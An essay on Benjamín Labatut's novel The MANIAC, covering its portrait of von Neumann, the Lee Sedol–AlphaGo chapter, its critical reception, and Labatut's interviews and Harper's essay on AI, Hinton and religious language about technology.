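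Von Neumann died of cancer in 1957 in a military hospital, under guard in case he revealed secrets. Dispatches' *Prisoners of Logic* quotes a scene in which a narrator asks von Neumann how he could calmly consider killing hundreds of millions of people in the Soviet Union but not face his own death. "That is entirely different," he replies. In another scene, the physicist Eugene Wigner, a friend since their schooldays, finds him drunk and sobbing as he struggles with the leather straps that observant Jews wear for prayer. Later, a military aide hears machines start up and von Neumann scream, and in the morning sees a blackened hand hanging from a trolley. Rojo takes this as an attempt to fuse the dying man with a computer. Labatut told Dalva that he had got as close to reality as he could and then asked himself what "didn't happen but should have happened".

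Labatut has given two reasons for denying von Neumann a voice. He told Publishers Weekly that no single perspective could do justice to such a life, and called the narrators "ghosts speaking around the grave". He also said that monsters lose their power when people see them up close, and he agreed when the interviewer compared von Neumann to the shark in *Jaws*. He told Dalva, "Monsters and gods should not be given a voice."

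The second reason explains the book better. If Labatut had wanted several perspectives, his witnesses would disagree more about the man. The Chilean critic Ricardo Vivallo, whom Fasano quotes, finds their voices indistinguishable and their view of von Neumann uniform, without nuance or contradiction. Labatut doesn't seem to mind. When a *Guardian* interviewer brought up capturing voices, he protested, "They're not important to me!", according to Turn and Work's *Benjamin Labatut interviewed in The Guardian*.

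### The portrait and the record

Marina von Neumann Whitman, an economist and the mathematician's daughter, is one of the book's narrators. She was 88 when Dalva telephoned her. She told him that the section about her father was neither "violence" nor "violation", though she had to sort out what was real in it and what was not. She was surprised that Labatut knew about a piece of graph paper she had carried in her pocket as a girl, which she had left out of her autobiography, *The Martian's Daughter*. Labatut said that such details are usually real and that he must have found this one somewhere, since he had spent a couple of years listening to recordings of his subjects. Her one complaint was that Labatut makes her say "hubby", a word she would never use.

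Dalva sensed that she had enjoyed the book, but he does not quote her saying so. He also reports no comment from her on the screams or the burnt hand, the scenes a daughter might mind most.

Nautilus checked two quotations in its review, which opens with a line Labatut gives to the physicist Richard Feynman about the first atomic bombs: "It was as if those awful things had a will of their own." The reviewer found no evidence that Feynman ever said it. That is unsurprising in a book of invented testimony, but the line sounds authentic enough to end up on lists of Feynman's sayings.

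The other quotation is genuine. Labatut's von Neumann says "For progress there is no cure", and Nautilus traces the line to the real man's 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?" The essay is less bleak than the line sounds on its own, because von Neumann goes on to argue that people can still find relative safety by using good judgement from day to day.

Readers can also mistake something real for invention. Labatut's von Neumann says it would be unethical for scientists "not to do what they know is feasible", whatever the consequences. The New York Review of Books describes this as Labatut speaking through the character. But Dyson's *Turing's Cathedral* quotes von Neumann's second wife, Klára, recalling that he said almost exactly that in 1945.

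### Lee Sedol against AlphaGo

"Lee or The Delusions of Artificial Intelligence" jumps to Seoul in March 2016, where Lee played five games against AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind. Labatut connects this part to the rest of the book through DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, who studies two of von Neumann's unfinished manuscripts for his doctorate.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The stones never move, but a player who completely surrounds an enemy stone removes it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. There are about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, far too many for a computer to search. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo to imitate strong human players and then had it improve by playing against itself. AlphaGo learned from millions more of these games to estimate each side's chance of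 winning from any position.

AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Lee lost the first three games, won the fourth and lost the fifth.

Move 37 came in the second game, when AlphaGo put a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white one on the fourth. Early in a game, experts mostly play on the third and fourth lines, where stones can secure territory along the side. Playing on the fifth seemed to give Lee that territory for nothing, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. The stone later helped black's positions elsewhere on the board. Lee called the move creative and "meaningful".

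In the fourth game, Lee was in trouble when he played move 78, pushing a white stone between two black ones near the centre, where AlphaGo seemed to have a large territory. AlphaGo misjudged the position, made increasingly obvious errors and eventually resigned. One commentator shouted that the move was "the hand of God".

The New York Review writes that moves 37 and 78 each had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of winning, but the figure was AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a human was to play each move. The program always chose the move it rated most likely to win. In *Flattened by Genius*, an essay in the newsletter according2plan, the DeepMind researcher Thore Graepel explains that it would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by twenty. It would never have played move 37 if it had rated the move's chance of winning so low. The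 low figure for move 78 helps explain why AlphaGo was unprepared for it when Lee played it. Rojo describes move 37 as a trap that showed the machine's capacity for deceit, but AlphaGo only chose a move that it rated highly and human experts didn't.

After Lee's victory, Labatut describes a burst of optimism about the new beauty that a human and a machine had created together, and then Lee's defeat in the last game. Labatut ends with Lee's retirement at 36 and with AlphaZero, a later program that learned without any human games. Dalva mistakenly names AlphaZero as Lee's opponent.

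The style changes too. Labatut told El Llanquihue that the narrator of this part is dry and factual, as if the artificial intelligence were telling its own story. The New York Review disliked the effect, remarking that parts of the account could have come from ChatGPT. Rojo wondered whether it was a parody of journalism. Labatut clearly achieved what he wanted, but a flat style can be dull to read even when it is deliberate.

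### Reception

Penguin Random House calls *The MANIAC* a national bestseller and says it was nominated for the Andrew Carnegie Medal, an American library prize. Most reviews in English were favourable, but critics disagreed about nearly every part of the book.

Critics disagreed most about the Go match. Becca Rothfeld of *The Washington Post* thought it the most extraordinary section, and Simon admired Labatut's nerve in ending a novel with 84 pages on the strategy of a board game. Garrett Biggs, in the *Chicago Review of Books*, thought it fell flat, and in April 2025 *The New York Review* considered it weaker than Labatut's best writing.

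Critics also disagreed about the chorus of narrators. Dispatches argued that it kept the book from being too solemn, even if the author's own voice sometimes shows through. Sam Byers of *The Guardian* loved the Ehrenfest chapter but thought that Labatut then took on too many voices and did too little to distinguish them. Several Chilean critics agreed about the voices, and Marcela Aguilar called them sketches and stereotypes. Some also considered the chorus a weak copy of the middle of Bolaño's *The Savage Detectives*, where dozens of witnesses describe two poets.

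Critics also disagreed about whether Labatut attacks genius or worships it. Simon reads the book as a condemnation of the "cult of rationality", with von Neumann as its demon. Steingart praises the research and the clear explanations of difficult mathematics, but finds the idea of the lone male genius outdated and the other characters reduced to sidekicks. She adds that mathematicians are no more prone to mental illness than plumbers. Rojo, a Marxist, doubts that exceptional minds drive history at all. Steingart's argument is more convincing, because turning von Neumann into a demon still gives him sole credit for work he shared with engineers, programmers and other mathematicians.

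Amaro called the book an excellent piece of popular journalism with little literature in it, and asked what a Chilean writer had added to these stories from the north. Fasano offers an answer, arguing that Labatut's scientists behave like shamans and that this magic is a hidden Latin American element that undermines science's claim to pure reason. He admits that he is reading against the grain, and Labatut doesn't appear to have intended this meaning.

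Reviewers disagreed about how much Labatut had made up. The Conversation's *Nuclear bombs, artificial intelligence and the madness of reason* calls the book "barely fictionalised", while a reviewer quoted in Book Marks' *The MANIAC* thinks the Faustian von Neumann may be its greatest departure from fact. Sasha Frere-Jones (2023), in *The MANIAC*, calls it all "fanfic, which is no insult".

Before publication, Labatut told Publishers Weekly, "I think I failed with this one." He was sure that *When We Cease to Understand the World* was a real "book" rather than a novel, which he considers the worst possible form. He said people would call the new one a novel and he would be ashamed. Most did, including Nautilus and The Millions, although Simon suspected that the label was mainly meant to help sell it.

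## What Labatut has said about artificial intelligence

Outside his fiction, Labatut has discussed AI mainly in his 2023 interviews about *The MANIAC* and in one long essay, "The Gods of Logic", which Harper's Magazine published in July 2024. In August 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT's public release, he told Publishers Weekly that it was terrible for AI to be "kind of being born" just as his book came out. "It's better to announce something that may never happen," he said, because that is more mysterious.

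Labatut's worry about the book was justified. Trapani (2024), in *Like the Web Is Part of the Spider*, warned that reading too much of the present into fiction can ruin it, but admitted that it was hard to read *The MANIAC* any other way. Even the cover reflects the time it was made. Its mushroom cloud looks like a photograph, but according to The New York Review of Books' *The Quantum Chaos of Literature* (2025), it came from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator.

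### The interviews of 2023

On 7 October 2023, four days after *The MANIAC* was published in the United States, Scott Simon interviewed Labatut for the public radio network NPR in *Benjamín Labatut's novel 'The Maniac' follows an AI scientist*. Simon asked what would happen to humanity if even its smartest people could not look out for its welfare. Labatut made no prediction, but said that people suddenly seemed unable to imagine the future and faced "a mist that nobody can see beyond", which he found both fascinating and terrifying. He said he had gone back to the 1930s and 1950s because the stories of those decades were like currents gathering into a storm, and the present was now at its eye.

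He also said that people were beginning to create an intelligence different from their own, which would open doors nobody had thought of. His example was the match between Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, which he said included two moves that had "never been considered in the entire history of humanity". That is an exaggeration, since AlphaGo estimated a very small chance that a human would play either move.

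Near the end, Simon said he had comforted himself with the idea that AI could not have written the novel. Labatut laughed and replied, "For now. For now." He added that nobody knows what AI can do, or what people can do with it. He was partly joking, but this was the closest he came to a forecast. The New York Review of Books compared some of the Go chapter to the output of ChatGPT, but its reviewer called Labatut's best pages the strongest argument that people have some ability no one can mechanise. The reviewer also conceded that nobody knows what is ahead.

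Kelsey Nowakowski's interview with Labatut for Lampoon is undated, but it probably comes from late 2023 or soon after, since it presents *The MANIAC* as his latest book. He told her that people have grown used to computers as a source of apps and better video games, and no longer notice how strange they are. He considers computation a greater power than splitting the atom. "We are handling the power that we used to ascribe to gods," he said. He called the computer a new god, which people carry in their phones and pray to by looking down at a screen. He used a similar image with Dalva, saying that he was trying to show "a certain genie in the equation".

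He does not mean this literally. He told Nowakowski that he was not asking anybody to pick up the Bible and believe in it, and that he treats mathematics "as if" it were a lost realm of gods and spirits. His point is that people adapt so fast that the extraordinary soon becomes ordinary. He thinks this is necessary for getting through the day, and that art should remind people of "the horrors and the wonders of the world".

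Labatut also said that people are "extruding" a part of themselves into AI systems, "mirroring our faults and our prejudices and our delirium". He concluded that there is no reason without some madness, and that even machines meant to be purely logical will carry human ghosts. He is right about prejudice, because chatbots learn from enormous amounts of text that people wrote. But the larger claim does not seem to fit AlphaZero, which appears at the end of The MANIAC. It never studied human games, so whatever is strange in its play did not come from people. Labatut had also told NPR that AI was a different intelligence from ours, and he has never explained how it can be so different and still mirror us.

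When Nowakowski said that she was somewhat afraid of the future, he told her to forget about it. He said that frightened people "start to chart out the future" because they can live with what is coming once they can picture it, but "the world doesn't work like that". He compared the present to a plane moving so fast that its own turbulence hides what lies ahead. He also pointed out that humanity had survived the horrors of the recent past: "For now, at least randomness has favored us." This is a fair warning against being too sure of either paradise or catastrophe, but it is of little use to people who have to make decisions, since they need some picture of the future, even a poor one.

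### "The Gods of Logic"

Labatut writes much more about the future in the Harper's essay. He opens by asking whether millions, billions or trillions of people died in the Butlerian Jihad, then reveals that it never happened. The American novelist Frank Herbert invented the war for the distant past of *Dune* (1965), when humanity destroyed its thinking machines and outlawed new ones. *Maniacal Visions* (2023), Plough's review of *The MANIAC*, had opened with the same war eight months before the essay. It traces the war's name to Samuel Butler, whose satire *Erewhon* (1872) features a writer who warns that people are building machines that will succeed them.

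Long passages of the essay appear in (Roughly) Daily's *We ceased to be the lunatic fringe. We're now the lunatic core*, a blog post named after a remark by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Labatut stresses that Herbert's rebels were also fighting a machinelike attitude in themselves. Without computers to think for them, people had to develop their own minds. He quotes Herbert's warning that those who handed their thinking to machines only allowed "other men with machines to enslave them". Labatut writes that this seemed quaint in the 1960s, when computers were huge, slow and fed with punched cards, but that the danger has become credible "only because so many of our dreams are threatening to come true".

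He means the dream of apotheosis, or becoming a god. He argues that since ancient times people have built altars and performed rituals to gain wisdom and power beyond their natural limits. His main example is the fire altar of the Vedas, India's oldest scriptures. Priests built the altar of bricks in the shape of a bird, hoping to develop a mind that could fly and conquer the skies. Labatut's interest in the ritual may come partly from Roberto Calasso, an Italian writer he often names as a model, who wrote *Ardor*, a long book about the Vedas.

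Labatut writes that the priests must have looked like "bricklayers gone mad" to anyone who did not know what they were making. He sees the same folly in the people who have built AI, which he calls "a soulless copy of certain aspects of our thinking". The most zealous of them believe it will help humanity reach the heavens and become immortal. The comparison captures how a vast technical project looks from outside, but engineers can test a program, while the priests had no way to check whether their altar worked.

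He then moves from the altar to three men who helped make AI possible. In the nineteenth century, the English mathematician George Boole turned logical reasoning into a kind of algebra. The American engineer Claude Shannon applied that algebra to electrical circuits. Hinton, Boole's great-great-grandson, helped develop neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting huge numbers of internal values called weights. This line of descent suits Labatut, since Bongers and Yagmour, in *Dos formas de hacerse cargo de la inteligencia artificial*, had already described *The MANIAC* as an exploration of AI through its genealogy.

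Hinton is Boole's descendant, but he spent much of his career opposing researchers who wanted to build intelligence out of explicit logical rules. Neural networks run on chips that use Boole's algebra, but they learn patterns that nobody has written down as logic. The title "The Gods of Logic" therefore fits Boole better than the systems Hinton fears.

Labatut writes that Hinton has changed from an evangelist into "a prophet of doom". Hinton says he changed because researchers had set out to copy human intelligence and had created a superior one. His most concrete argument is that these systems can come back to life, because anyone who has stored a network's weights can run them on new hardware after the old hardware fails. "So, we've got immortality," Hinton said. "But it's not for us." Labatut connects this with the Vedic gods, who also escaped death.

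Labatut then looks for a hidden motive. He suggests that Hinton may have unconsciously believed that God had chosen him, and not Boole, to discover the mechanisms of thought. Boole believed that pain was an instrument of God's will. Hinton does not believe in God, but for more than seventeen years a back injury kept him from sitting, and he ate his meals on his knees, like a monk at an altar, as Labatut puts it. The injury is real, but it doesn't support the theory. Labatut is speculating about a living scientist's inner life as he does with Heisenberg and Schwarzschild in his fiction, but readers have less reason to expect invention in an essay. The speculation also distracts them from the reason Hinton gave, which someone could check.

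In the last, more careful part of the essay, Labatut says that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is less likely than AI's ordinary effects on society, culture and the economy, and "perhaps even impossible". He thinks the fear of it persists because it touches an ancient part of the mind that remembers beasts outside the cave. In his view, an AI apocalypse would differ from nuclear war or wildfires because it would come from reason and intelligence, which people have always considered good.

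He recommends adding fiction to science and politics as a way to "sound out the future", because the danger exceeds what anybody can understand or manage. In *Dune* he finds the Golden Path, a way for humanity to escape tyranny and extinction by becoming more diverse and less predictable. He had told Nowakowski that he had no interest in imagining possible worlds, and that the wildest visions of the future were failing. He may have changed his mind by 2024, or he may have turned to *Dune* only because he needed an ending.

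Labatut's conclusion is milder than the material he draws on. He writes that AI is already here, but people can still decide what to do with it and what limits to set. He says they should never give themselves over to systems that are neither alive nor conscious, "at least not yet", and should stop AI from giving ever more power to the few who can build it. He ends with Herbert's commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." If followed as a rule, it would ban much of the research he has described, but he asks readers only to consider it as a warning.

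### What he leaves out

He appears to have made no further public statement about AI in 2025 or 2026, so the Harper's essay is his latest. In the essay and the interviews, he does not give a probability, propose a specific law or offer a technical argument of his own. The closest he comes to a technical argument is the point about immortality, which is Hinton's. He takes a political position in calling for limits on the power of AI's builders, but he does not say what the limits should be or who should enforce them.

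Labatut has never claimed to be an expert. He told Dalva, "I don't have definite views," but he was explaining why he dislikes interviews, not discussing AI. He told Lampoon, "I don't understand mathematics," and added that anyone who really understands something has nothing interesting to say about it. That belief is convenient for a novelist, but it is plainly untrue of many scientists.

Labatut is more persuasive when he worries about the loss of understanding. Describing Ehrenfest to Publishers Weekly, he said that people who go on creating what they don't understand are on "an incredibly dangerous road", and that many of them "kind of gave up on understanding". AI had not yet settled any of the great problems of mathematics when he said in 2023 that nobody knew what it could do, and in 2024 that it copied parts of human thought. *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived* (Ball, 2026) reports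 that by late November 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, in 17 million lines of code that people essentially cannot read.

### Gods and electrical sockets

Critics of religious language about AI say that it hides the people and equipment behind the technology. The Immanent Frame, a forum on religion and public life, argues, without mentioning Labatut, that talk of gods draws attention away from mines, cooling systems and undersea cables. It adds that such talk makes the power of technology companies look eternal, when people could have developed the same tools differently. Chicago Review of Books (2023) remarks that the characters in *The MANIAC* keep "making gods where others see an electrical socket". Labatut has done the same, calling the computer a god in an interview.

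Ecker (2025), in *Inhuman Intelligence*, applies a Marxist version of this criticism to *The MANIAC*. Ecker argues that Labatut fears a future in which a non-human intelligence governs the world, but does not notice that capital is such an intelligence and already governs it, by organising how people work and who gets what they produce. The objection is stronger against the book than against the essay, where Labatut mentions the billions invested in AI and the few people who control it, though he gives them much less attention than gods and prophets.

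The statistician and computer scientist Michael I. Jordan would probably object to Labatut's faith in fiction. In an interview with Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he called superintelligence a science-fiction term and said that such talk does serious harm once it dominates public debate. But he allowed that society sometimes needs to discuss far-fetched things. Labatut wants fiction to accompany science and politics, not replace them, so the two disagree mostly about how much far-fetched talk the public can handle.

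On the other side, a reviewer in Plough, a Christian magazine, says that Labatut's humanistic and theological language gives readers a "superior vernacular" for criticism and warning. The reviewer thinks the main question is how to preserve people's humanity and moral responsibility, which a list of technical risks does not answer. This point does not depend on believing in God. The epigraph from Robert Greene's play about the medieval friar Roger Bacon recalls the Brazen Head, a legendary talking metal head, and Ed Simon observes that the possibility of artificial intelligence haunted people long before anyone could build it.

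The best evidence for Labatut's approach comes from the AI industry. Arc, a magazine about religion, reports that engineers have described their work as "creating God" or as becoming gods themselves, and that in 2015 a former Google engineer founded a church to worship AI. A writer who ignored such talk would leave out part of the story. Labatut's religious language therefore describes the builders' hopes much better than it explains their machines. But promising a god may also help a company attract investors. Labatut mentions the suspicion that superintelligence is a horror story told to raise money, then drops it within the same sentence and returns to the monsters outside the cave.
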